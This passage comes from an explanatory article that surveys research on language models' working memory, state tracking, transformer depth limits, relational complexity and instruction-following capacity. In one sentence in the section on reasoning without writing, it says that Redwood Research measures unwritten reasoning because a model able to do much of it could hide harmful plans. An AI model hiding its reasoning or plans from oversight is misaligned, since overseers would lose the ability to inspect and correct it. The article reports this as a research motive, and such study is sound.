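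This is a strong objection to earlier claims that GPT-3.5 had a human-like memory capacity of about three items, but a weaker one to Gong's results, because those models saw the correct answers to earlier items. Gong also checked whether another value of N would fit the models' answers better. It did in 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or above.

Hu and Lewis's format may also have made the task easier, because writing the letter down separates retrieving it from comparing it. In N-back tests by de Langis and colleagues, the same Llama model scored only 82% at both N = 2 and N = 3. They used different prompts and a compressed version of the model, so writing the letter down may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap shows that an N-back score depends a lot on how researchers give the test.

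### Good storage and poor control

De Langis and colleagues dispute that models have a small working memory. On tests that require remembering items while checking sums or sentences, the six 2024 models they tested scored between 66% and 99%, while people scored roughly 50%. The models did much worse on tests of control, meaning the ability to ignore distractions and adapt to new information.

In one of these, the flanker task, a model has to respond to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB. When the surrounding letters called for a different response, models were 40% to 60% accurate, compared with at least 93% for people. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, an earlier version of the study, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) note that models might simply have trouble identifying the centre of a string. Thinking tokens raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on these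 strings from 47% to 91%.

They helped less in a card-sorting test, where the sorting rule changes without warning and the only clue is whether the last answer was right. Healthy adults score about 77%, but none of the models scored more than 53%, with or without thinking. Some were still thinking when they reached the 30,000-token limit.

Gong attributes the problem to working memory and de Langis and colleagues do not, but their findings fit together well. In both studies, the models have the information they need but fail to use the right part of it. Much of the disagreement is about whether "working memory" includes using the right information.

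Suketu Patel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with the Stroop test, in which people must name the ink colour of a colour word instead of reading the word. *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o named the colours correctly 91% of the time for lists of five mismatched words, but 1% for lists of 20. It was almost perfect when the coloured text was a row of Xs, so it could evidently see the colours. In an example from *AI fails classic attention test* (PNAS Nexus), Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the Stroop test from an image of ten words but still got three wrong.

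Here the interference comes from a strong habit of reading words, rather than from similar items earlier in the context. Patel argues that transformers lack a mechanism that lets an instruction override such a habit. But he also expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists, and notes that models which write code tend to solve the test perfectly. He regards using code as avoiding the test. That objection makes sense if the aim is to study attention, but matters less to someone who only needs the right answer.

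### What changes when models can think

Gong's results don't show how well current models do on N-back, because the models tested had to answer without thinking tokens and most were small even when they came out. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 people and nine models ten memory tests, including 1-back to 3-back. The models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and several much smaller ones, were all close to perfect on every test, with or without thinking tokens.

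One of the tests used statements such as "Alice moved to Boston" to update where people lived, with questions after every two statements. The models' success on it is consistent with the failures on overwritten values, which appeared with dozens of keys and up to hundreds of updates per key. It shows that recent models can easily handle a few changes of address or hotel dates.

Whether thinking tokens help seems to depend partly on whether the model can write down what it needs to remember. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, compared models with thinking on and off. When models had to track four objects as they swapped places, thinking improved 12 of 13 models, and the median model could follow 4.6 times as many swaps. But when models had to count a long row of identical symbols without tools, the median improvement across 77 models was zero, even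 though thinking used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a model can write "the ball is in box 3" and check it against the text, but a note that it has counted 40 symbols doesn't help it find the 41st when they all look the same.

They also examined six open models and found a result that partly matches Gong's. When a row was too long for a model to count, its early layers still contained a signal that rose with the true number of symbols, but this signal didn't reach the answer. Unlike the position of a lure, the exact count was no longer readable anywhere they looked, so the model had lost some of the information and failed to use what remained.

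## Tracking a shuffled list: how many updates a model can follow

A shuffled list is a simple test of state tracking, because the text gives every change but never the current order. Suppose that five objects sit in a row and someone swaps them four times:

| Step | Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | apple, book, coin, die, egg |
| 1 | swap positions 1 and 3 | coin, book, apple, die, egg |
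| 2 | swap positions 3 and 5 | coin, book, egg, die, apple |
| 3 | swap positions 2 and 3 | coin, egg, book, die, apple |
| 4 | swap positions 1 and 5 | apple, egg, book, die, coin |

The model is given the starting order and the four instructions, and has to output the item in position 5. No line of the text contains the answer. The order of the swaps also matters, since doing step 2 before step 1 would put the egg in position 1 instead of the coin.

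### One layer per update

The obvious method is to work out each order from the one before:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the order after step $t$, $x_t$ is the instruction and $f$ is the rule for applying it. Mozer and colleagues point out that a transformer using this method needs a deeper layer for every update, because later tokens can use a result only in layers above the one that computed it. If the model works out the first order at layer 5, it can work out the second at layer 6 at the earliest and the third at layer 7. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so it could follow at most 80 updates this way, and fewer in practice because reading the instructions and producing an answer also take up layers.

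Mozer and colleagues illustrate poor state tracking with the number-guessing game described earlier, in which Gemini 3 Thinking ignored the number it had written down. A model can play this game without choosing a number, as long as it keeps track of the range its answers still allow. When the researchers played against Gemini 3 Fast, it answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, although no number is both below 41 and above 70.

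Tracking three guesses is very unlikely to require more layers than a modern model has, and all the model's earlier answers were in the context. The transcript therefore shows that the model tracks a range unreliably, but not that it failed because it had too few layers.

### Combining updates in pairs

A model can combine swaps in groups instead of applying them one at a time. In the example, swaps 1 and 2 together move the object in position 1 to position 5, the one in position 3 to position 1, and the one in position 5 to position 3. Swaps 3 and 4 together exchange the objects in positions 2 and 3, and those in positions 1 and 5. A model can work out both combined moves in the same layer, then combine them in the next. This works because combining swaps is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't affect the result, although the order still does.

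Each round of combining halves the number of moves left, so $n$ updates take about $\log_2 n$ rounds:

| Updates | Steps, one update at a time | Rounds, combining in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 |
| 64 | 64 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to $\log n$ can track any system with a finite number of states through $n$ updates. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for every $n$.

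The theorem is about lists that grow without limit, and the fixed number of layers in a real model is quite large. If each round took four layers, an 80-layer model could complete 20 rounds, enough for about a million updates. Models fail after far fewer updates, so their depth doesn't explain the failures unless they also use it inefficiently.

### Why five objects are the hard case

In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This class is defined using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. It contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve if their gates can test whether most of their inputs are 1 and their size grows at most polynomially with the input length $n$. Such circuits can add, multiply and count. A second class, NC¹, allows the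 depth to grow with $\log n$ but gives each gate only two inputs. The theoretical limit on transformers depends on the conjecture that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰.

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains that composing rearrangements of five objects is "NC¹-complete". This means that if a fixed number of layers could solve this problem, every problem in NC¹ could be solved the same way. The result comes from a 1989 proof by David Barrington.

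His proof builds logic gates from shuffles. Each gate performs one rearrangement, $a$, then another, $b$, then undoes $a$, then undoes $b$. If either rearrangement is left out, the remaining steps cancel and the objects return to their original order. The order can change only when both are present, so the sequence works like an AND gate. With five objects, the resulting rearrangement can serve as an input to another gate of the same kind, so shuffles can imitate a whole circuit. This fails with four objects or fewer, because the effect always vanishes by the third level of nesting.

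*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking into four classes of increasing difficulty. The examples here are added for illustration:

| What updates can do | Example | Are fixed layers enough in theory? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a value that never changes | the date of the concert | yes |
| Replace a value with a stated one | "Berlin is now 4 to 7 June" | yes |
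| Change a value depending on what it was, with limited interaction | flipping a light switch, shuffling four objects | yes |
| Change values without restriction | shuffling five objects | no, if the conjecture holds |

Tracking repeatedly overwritten values, the task in the previous section, belongs in the second row, and many models failed at it. We know from theory which tasks a fixed-depth transformer can't do at every length, but models also do badly on tasks well within its limits.

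### Writing each order down

Writing down the list's order as it changes removes the depth limit, because each written order re-enters the model at the first layer. The number of updates the model can follow then depends on how much it can write and how accurately it applies each swap.

*Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) tested how well models track three people swapping places in a line. After up to ten swaps, the model had to say whether one person was to the left or right of another, so guessing would give 50%. After two or more swaps, Llama 3 70B scored between 34% and 66% without written reasoning and between 72% and 90% with it. GPT-3.5 gained much less from written reasoning. Its score with reasoning fell from 85% after one swap to 56% after two, presumably because it made mistakes in the steps. GPT-4o scored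 at least 96% with or without written reasoning.

Mozer and colleagues accept that writing down each change works but call it a "cop out" for ordinary understanding. They argue that people reading a novel don't have to keep reminding themselves how two characters are related, and that a model that records every small change uses up time and space in its context window. This objection is about efficiency, and for a task such as keeping hotel bookings consistent, a correct answer is worth a few hundred extra tokens.

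### What networks learn from training

A network may be able to represent a method but never learn it. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained transformers to compose rearrangements and examined what they learned. Some learned to combine moves in groups, much as in the pairwise method above. Others first used a shortcut called parity, which is whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Parity is easy to compute and rules out half of the 120 possible orders of five objects. These models then combined groups of moves to choose among the other 60. Both methods work at the lengths used in training, but neither applies the updates one after another.

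Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much training data this takes. They compared small six-layer transformers with recurrent networks, which read one item at a time and carry a single state forward. In over 200,000 training runs, they looked for the fewest examples each network needed to learn a task.

One task was to tell whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, which is the same as tracking whether a light is on or off as its switch is flipped. When training gave only the final answers, the transformer needed 549 examples to learn sequences of up to 10 items, and it didn't learn sequences of up to 20 with any amount of data tested. A one-layer recurrent network needed 21 examples for sequences of up to 10 items and 64 for sequences of up to 20.

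Written steps helped the transformer greatly. In another task, the networks added up numbers and kept only the remainder after dividing by 5. With the partial sums written out after the input, the transformer learned to do this for up to 20 numbers from about 1,700 examples. But it seemed to learn each length separately. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured this with a "sharing factor":

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{examples needed by separate models, one per length}}{\text{examples needed by one model for all lengths}}$$

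A factor $\kappa$ well above 1 means training at one length helps with the others. For the transformer with written steps and lengths from 2 to 10, $\kappa$ was 0.28, so one model for all nine lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as nine separate models put together. The same pattern held for rearrangements of five objects.

On sequences twice as long, the transformers did no better than guessing, even those that wrote out the steps. Writing out steps lets a transformer handle longer sequences in theory, but these transformers had learned nothing that carried over to them. They were tiny networks trained only on this exercise. Large language models learn from far more varied text, so we shouldn't expect them to fail as completely. But the experiment shows that training on step-by-step examples alone doesn't guarantee that a model learns a general method.

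Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* offers some evidence in the other direction, because the depth that transformers needed in practice to learn state tracking closely matched the depth that the theory required. Depth therefore matters, but training has to lead the network to a method that uses it.

### A multiplication failure that training could fix

Multiplying large numbers without writing down intermediate steps raises the same question. When you multiply two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right in the answer depends on four pairs of digits and on everything carried over from earlier columns. Transformers trained in the normal way do badly at this kind of multiplication.

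*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares a normally trained transformer that failed to learn multiplication with one that succeeded. The successful one first learned with written steps, which were gradually removed during training so that it had to do them internally. It learned to combine the right digits across long distances, while the normally trained one learned a method that missed some of these connections. Adding a training objective that rewarded keeping track of the running sum was enough for the network to learn multiplication. It therefore had the capacity, but the usual objective of predicting the next token hadn't led it to the right method.

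*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of multiplication to how we write numbers down. If the products of all pairs of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can do it. The layout is less useful for a language model, which receives the digits in a row and would have to build the grid itself.

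### Recurrent alternatives

Recurrent networks avoid the depth problem because they can pass their state from one token to the next without moving it to a deeper layer. But traditional recurrent networks are slower to train, because they have to process the tokens of a training text in sequence, while a transformer can process them all at once.

State-space models, such as Mamba, are a newer type of recurrent network that developers can train in parallel. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that the way the common versions achieve this gives them the same limit as transformers. Mozer and colleagues point to a modified version of a later design, DeltaNet, that can track states ordinary transformers can't and still trains in parallel. They also cite a 2026 model from the Allen Institute for AI that mixes layers of this kind with ordinary attention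 and outperforms either type alone.

A mixture makes sense because recurrent networks have a weakness too. They compress everything they have read into one state, which makes details hard to retrieve later. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, recurrent networks did worse than transformers when they had to read the whole list before writing out the partial sums.

Running the same layers several times, as GPT-6 Astra reportedly does to a limited extent, is a different kind of recurrence because each new state must still appear later in the stack than the last. Mozer and colleagues conclude that this repetition raises the limit on how many updates a model can follow but doesn't remove it.

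### The Deterministic Horizon

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), the longest study of failures at this kind of task, argues that the transformer architecture limits models to a few dozen exact steps, and that more thinking or training won't raise that limit.

In Guo and colleagues' main test, a model must rearrange a list of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbouring items. They measured each puzzle's difficulty by the smallest number of swaps needed to solve it. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. Across 12 models, accuracy fell below 50% at between 19 and 31 swaps. The researchers call this point the deterministic horizon.

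They explain the decline with an error rate that rises during the task. If the chance of a mistake is $\epsilon_0$ at the start and grows steadily, the chance of getting through $d$ steps without one is roughly

$$P(d) \approx \exp\left(-\epsilon_0 d - \frac{\gamma d^2}{2L}\right)$$

where $\gamma/L$ is the increase in the error rate per step. For GPT-4o, they set $\epsilon_0$ to 0.02 and $\gamma/L$ to 0.001. The error rate then doubles from 2% to about 4% by the 22nd step, which is where $P$ falls to 50%. With a constant rate of 2%, that would happen at about 35 steps. The formula also shows how demanding high reliability is, since a 95% chance of success allows only about 2.4 steps.

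On puzzles needing more than 20 swaps, the models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning in text, and 76% to 94% when they could call a program that finds the solution. Most of the remaining errors occurred when the model passed the puzzle to the program or copied out its answer. The result is good evidence for using the program but weaker evidence about state tracking, because the program solves the whole puzzle and the model only has to hand it over. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is an upper limit on the benefit of tools, since their program never makes a mistake.

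### Is there an architectural ceiling?

Guo and colleagues derive a limit on how many states one attention layer can distinguish. With rough guesses about GPT-4o's design, the limit comes to about 18,425 bits of information. Storing the order of 16 items takes about 44 bits, so the limit is more than 400 times what the task requires. They acknowledge that the limit doesn't constrain the model on this task, and argue instead that the model reads its state less clearly as its reasoning gets longer.

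Their measurements support this only in part. In five open models, attention became more spread out and accuracy fell with each step. But both change with depth, so the correlation can't show that one causes the other. They calculate that the measured spread accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. They attribute the rest to declining attention to the tokens that matter, which they didn't measure separately.

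Their other main argument is that training barely helped. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 worked solutions of the ideal length, and its accuracy on the harder puzzles rose by 0.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning one small model on so little data is a weak test of an architectural limit. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned some tasks only after millions of examples, and changing the format could cut the number needed by a factor of a thousand.

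The horizon increased with model size, from 19 or 20 swaps in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to 28 in those with 70 or 72 billion. Guo and colleagues relate this to the width of the network, but with only four models they can't rule out other explanations. OpenAI's o3-mini had the longest horizon, 31, ahead of the larger o3 at 29. The researchers attribute this to how o3-mini reasons, which suggests that training can change the horizon.

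The 12 models are also old by now. They include GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 from 2024, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.5, is from late 2025. The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their measured horizons may understate what even those versions can do.

### Following swaps instead of finding them

The strongest evidence against a general ceiling at 19 to 31 steps comes from Dai and Fan's test with four objects, mentioned in the previous section, which included some of the same models. It asks where one object ended up after a list of swaps, so a model has to follow the swaps but doesn't have to find them. Dai and Fan estimated the largest number of swaps at which each model still usually answered correctly:

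| Model | Swaps found at 50% accuracy (Guo and colleagues) | Swaps followed (Dai and Fan) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29 | at least 400 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | at least 328 with thinking, 131 without |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | at least 60 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 5 to 7, answering immediately |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 3, answering immediately |

GPT-5.2 followed at least 700 swaps with thinking and only 4 without, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed 550 with thinking. Figures marked "at least" are minimums because the models reached their limit of 8,192 output tokens. These models can evidently track an exact state for hundreds of steps when they can write it down.

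Dai and Fan's task is easier in some ways. Four objects have only 24 possible orders, and a model that knows which object to follow can ignore the other three. Fixed-depth transformers can also handle four objects in theory, so it is more surprising that GPT-5.2 without thinking lost track after four swaps. The comparison doesn't show how many swaps models could follow with 16 items, but it does mean that Guo and colleagues' horizon is specific to their puzzle and testing conditions, not a general limit on exact steps.

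The scores without thinking may also be too high, because some models could have written out steps even with thinking turned off. Dai and Fan told the models to reply with one number, but they accepted replies that included an explanation and ended with the right number.

Dai and Fan also checked where the models go wrong. Around and beyond each model's limit, the models could still report the last swap correctly 89% of the time. When told the current positions, they answered the question correctly 96% of the time. But beyond the limit, they placed the object correctly only 20% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. The models could read the instructions and use a known state, but failed to update it.

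The researchers also edited the state directly in the open model Gemma 4 26B. Using two histories that differed only in the first of two swaps, they copied the model's activations for the last swap from one history into the other. The model then gave the location from the wrong history in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% when they copied its own activations back. It still reported the first swap correctly every time. So the activations near the end held at least part of the current state, separately from the record of past swaps. When the model could think before answering, it went through the written swaps again and got the right location in 38 of 39 cases.

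### Counting identical items

Thinking made it easier for models to follow swaps, but it didn't help the median model count identical symbols (see the previous section). Dai and Fan measured how far 205 models could count before their answers were usually wrong. The median was 50 symbols, and the highest was 627, by Claude Opus 4.

The median rose only 1.6-fold between the earliest and latest models tested, while context windows grew about 80-fold. Claude Fable 5, from 2026, counted to 317. Counting should be easy in theory, since the order of the items doesn't matter and even fixed-depth circuits can count. When Gemini 3.7 Flash went wrong, its answer was exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 cases. Another leading model counted 89 letters when commas separated them but only 19 when section signs did, although a general counting method wouldn't depend on the punctuation.

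It's less clear whether this matters for useful work. Dai and Fan found that models that count further tend to complete longer tasks in tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Among 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after allowing for general ability. But they found this correlation by comparing counting with 66 benchmarks, and counting didn't reliably improve predictions of task length for models from other companies. Across four versions of Claude Opus, task length rose from 100 to 719 minutes while the counting limit stayed near 600. An agent can also count symbols with one line of code.

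The first version of Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* went further and claimed that counting and complex problem-solving compete for the same limited resource. When Dai and Fan later repeated such tests five times with two models, only one of the additional tasks lowered each model's counting limit more than the matched controls did, and for one of the models even that difference was uncertain. Counting and problem-solving may still share a resource, but the evidence for this is weak.

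### How much can a model do without writing?

Researchers also measure unwritten reasoning by how long a person would need to answer the same question. Redwood Research's *measuring no cot math time horizon* asked models to answer easy mathematics problems immediately, and estimated how long a person would need for problems that a model gets right half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated the human times, based on a typical participant in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Redwood is interested in unwritten reasoning because a model that can do a lot of it could hide harmful plans more easily.

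The rough estimates given earlier, measured in minutes of human work, rise sharply from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, but they can't be converted into a number of updates. With thinking off, GPT-5.4 usually lost track after four swaps, which a person can follow in a few seconds. A question that takes a person several minutes may require a lot of knowledge, or many calculations that a model can do in parallel, but only a short chain of dependent steps. We therefore can't infer from Astra's estimate how many swaps it could follow without writing anything down, or how much of the jump came from running layers repeatedly and how much from training.

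## Problems in which many variables must be considered together

A model follows a shuffled list by applying one swap at a time to a known order. Other problems are harder to split up because a single step, such as choosing new dates for Berlin after the friend moves the dinner, depends on several things at once.

*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) argued that this kind of dependence limits human thinking more than the number of items a person must store. The paper defines a task's relational complexity as the number of interacting variables a person must keep in mind together during the most complex step, using the least demanding method available. In one of its examples, choosing a restaurant relates two variables, money and the restaurant, if the choice depends only on money. It relates three if people also spend more on important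 occasions, but mainly when they have plenty of money. Hunger can add a fourth. Halford and colleagues concluded from earlier experiments that adults can handle roughly one four-way relation at a time.

A long task can have low relational complexity. Counting the peas in a box takes many steps, but none of them is demanding. A short question can be much harder, such as which day tomorrow is if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. (It is Wednesday.)

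People get around the limit by dividing a task into steps or by combining several variables into one. For example, speed combines distance and time into a single number, which is easier to reason about, but people can't work out the distance or the time from the speed alone.

### One puzzle at three levels

Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used reasoning test, shows a grid of shapes with one missing. The same idea works with numbers:

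| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 5 | ? |

The complexity depends on the rule for the missing number:

| Rule | Numbers needed | Complexity | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the number above | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Add the two numbers to the left | 3, 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Add the two numbers to the left and the two above | 3, 5, 4, 6 | 4 | 18 |

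Fesser, Fang and colleagues (2026) count complexity this way in *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL*. Their benchmark, REL, contains puzzles from algebra, biology and chemistry. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 on it.

In the algebra puzzles, the models received a grid of numbers and eight possible answers, so guessing would score 12.5%. The models had to work out the rule from the rest of the grid.

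| Rule | Complexity, as REL counts it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each row repeats one number | 1 | nearly perfect |
| Each row changes by a fixed amount | 2 | nearly perfect |
| Each row has the same numbers in a different order | length of the row | about 12% for Claude and Gemini at 30 by 30 |
| The last number in a row combines all the others | length of the row | at 9 by 9, only GPT-5.2 beat guessing, with 21% |
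| Each number is the sum of 4 earlier ones (3D grid) | 4 | 56–64% on small grids, 77–87% on large ones |
| Each number is the sum of 5 earlier ones (3D grid) | 5 | 41–50% on small grids, 53–64% on large ones |
| Each number is the sum of its neighbours (3D grid) | 6 | about 12% at every size |

A large grid can therefore be easy. On the first two rules, accuracy reached 91% even with 30 rows and 30 columns, because a solver needs only one or two of the 900 positions. A three-dimensional grid of 27 numbers was much harder. For the sums of four or five numbers, a larger grid helped, presumably because it contained more examples of the rule.

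The neighbour rule, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 7, is harder to interpret. The paper's main text gives it a complexity of six, but the appendix describes sums of four neighbours. If the appendix is right, this rule is as complex as one the models usually solved, so something else must have made it so hard.

### Separating complexity from prompt length

Distantly related species sometimes evolve the same stretch of DNA independently. In REL's main biology test, a model receives a family tree and DNA sequences from many taxa (species or other groups). It has to name exactly those taxa that share a pattern they didn't inherit from a recent common ancestor. Fesser and colleagues measure complexity by the number of these taxa. Average accuracy fell from 35% with 4 of them to 1% with 25.

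The input needn't get longer as this number rises. A tree of 50 taxa comes with 50 sequences whether 4 or 25 of them share the pattern. Fesser and colleagues also varied the other features of the puzzles, then fitted a regression for each model. It predicted success from five factors together, which were the number of taxa sharing the pattern, the prompt length, the sequence length, the share of each sequence that the pattern took up, and the distance between the taxa on the tree. They then measured how much of the explainable variation in success each factor accounted for by itself:

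| Model | Number of taxa sharing the pattern | Next strongest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24% | share of the sequence taken up by the pattern, 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | prompt length, 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | distance between taxa, 6% |

The number of taxa was almost unrelated to the other factors, so the regression could separate its effect from theirs. This is good evidence that longer prompts didn't cause most of the decline. But the pattern's size also had a large effect over a wider range. When the pattern took up less than 5% of the sequence, no model got more than 2.6% of the questions right.

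The regression also can't show why more taxa make the task harder. An answer counts as correct only if it names every one of them, so each additional taxon is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a model has the same independent chance of getting each taxon right. To get all 4 right 35% of the time, it needs a chance of about 77% for each. Its chance of getting all 25 right is then

$$0.77^{25} \approx 0.0014$$

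or about 0.1%, which is even lower than the 1% that the models scored. Isolated omissions could therefore produce the whole decline, without any special difficulty in considering 25 taxa together. Gemini's errors fit this explanation, since it often found part of the group and left out the rest. Claude's don't fit it as well, because it often identified relevant taxa and then talked itself out of them.

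A second biology test avoids this problem because the answer is a single choice from a short list. The model is given measurements of how well a protein works with every combination of certain mutations, and must choose how the mutations interact. In one example, the protein scores 2.40 without mutations, 1.75 with the first, 1.25 with the second and 0.57 with both. On their own, the mutations lower the score by 0.65 and 1.15, so if they act independently, the protein with both should score 0.60. The measured score is close to that, so independence is the right answer, and finding it requires all four numbers.

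GPT-5.2 was right 76% to 83% of the time with two mutations and 7% to 12% of the time with six, where guessing would score 25%. But six mutations have 64 combinations, so the model also had far more arithmetic to do. GPT-5.2 did better with four mutations than with three on every dataset that included both, so accuracy didn't fall steadily.

### More thinking, examples and a chemistry toolkit

Fesser and colleagues tried several ways to improve the results. Raising the limit on thinking tokens from 4,096 to 16,384 added only about 2 to 3 percentage points on two of the algebra rules. For example, GPT-5.2's score on the rule with sums of four numbers rose from 64.8% to 68.0%. Telling the models to work through the biology task in four steps raised accuracy from 45% to 65% with 4 taxa, but accuracy with 25 taxa stayed at 5%. Running GPT-5.2 five times and keeping its best answer barely improved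 results on the harder puzzles.

A worked example raised scores on the chemistry tasks by 3 to 7 points. In the easiest task, the model must decide whether all the molecules in a list are isomers, meaning that they contain the same atoms connected in different ways. Accuracy rose from 56% with 5 molecules to 71% with 50. In the hardest task, the model sees some of the isomers with a given formula and must list the missing ones, an average of 29. The models found 26% of them. GPT-5.4 found only 9% even with RDKit, a standard chemistry toolkit, so the toolkit didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.2 found 10% to 14% without it, but comparing two different models can't show how much the toolkit helped.

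Fesser and colleagues conclude from these results that current models have an intrinsic difficulty tracking many connections at once. Fesser adds in an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute that the models failed well before they reached their memory limits (John, 2026, *New Study Sheds Light on the Kinds of Reasoning Tasks*).

### Is complexity really the cause?

The algebra results suggest another explanation. On the rule where each row reorders the same numbers, Claude often went back and forth between several possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, the rule was usually right, and Claude could then almost always work out the missing number. At least in these cases, the model could combine the numbers but didn't find the rule in time. A limit of 16,384 tokens is therefore too low to show what the model could do with more tokens.

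Rules that involve more numbers also take more searching to discover. Suppose a solver knows that a number in a three-dimensional grid is the sum of some of its 26 neighbours, but not which ones. There are 325 ways to choose two neighbours, 14,950 ways to choose four and 230,230 ways to choose six. Accuracy could fall because the search gets longer, even if each step stays easy.

This difficulty also affects how REL counts complexity. Halford and colleagues' definition depends on the easiest available method, and someone who knows the rule can add a long row one number at a time, using only the running total and the next number at each step. Fesser and colleagues apply this reasoning to the isomer test but not to sums. They give the isomer test a complexity of 2, even with 50 molecules, because a model can check the molecules one by one. *To appraise developmental difficulty or mental demand,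 relational complexity is not enough* (1998), a commentary published with Halford and colleagues' original paper, used several tasks as counterexamples to their method of counting complexity.

The toolkit test was also narrow. RDKit reads and compares molecules, but Fesser and colleagues used another program, Surge, to generate the full lists of isomers for their answer key. A fairer test of tools would let the model write and run any code. For the sums in the example above, a short program could check all 230,230 choices of six neighbours in seconds.

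REL shows convincingly that input size is a poor guide to difficulty. The evidence that models can't handle many variables at once is much weaker, because the harder puzzles also required more searching, more arithmetic or longer answers. The three main models are also about a year old, and scores from that period can go out of date quickly, as they did on a well-known test of how many instructions a model can follow.

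### Many separate requirements

In that test, called IFScale, a model has to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words, such as "customer" and "revenue". *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 20 models. With 500 specified words, the best model included only 68% of them. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, were almost perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and weaker models lost most of their accuracy early on. When there were many specified words, the errors were mostly missing words rather than words in the wrong form.

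In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported a rerun of the test with newer models. They did so well with 500 words that Arize extended the list to 10,000. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro included just over half at 2,000. Arize sells AI monitoring tools, but it published its code and data, and its results for three of the original models were close to the earlier ones.

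IFScale's requirements are almost completely independent of each other. Once "revenue" is in the report, adding "customer" doesn't undo it. The list is also in the prompt, and the model can work through it in order. So the test shows that a model can handle thousands of items, but not that it can satisfy that many requirements of every kind.

Even separate rules get harder to follow when they apply more often. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model, rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing.

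Models can handle far fewer requirements when these apply to the whole text and must all be met. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 requirements. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e", using no word longer than eight letters and including "solar", "carbon" and "wind". GPT-5.5, which could include thousands of words in Arize's test, did best, but once there were seven requirements it met them all less than half the time. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three requirements or fewer.

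Vasileva looked for pairs of requirements that interfere with each other and found very few. Failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all $k$ requirements is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one:

$$P(\text{all}) \approx p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_k$$

With seven requirements and a 90% chance of meeting each, the product is only 48%. (The formula applies to a particular model and set of requirements. It doesn't work with averages over all 15 models, because a few strong models account for many of the successes.)

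The chance of meeting each requirement also fell as Vasileva added more. With each addition, accuracy fell about twice as much for requirements about the structure of the text as for those about particular words or letters. It fell most for requirements that a model has to monitor throughout its writing. Making the models plan before writing didn't help, and letting them correct themselves or try five times helped them meet only one or two more requirements.

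### Requirements that constrain each other

In a travel plan, meeting one requirement can make another impossible, and a planner who fills in the days one at a time may discover the conflict only at the end.

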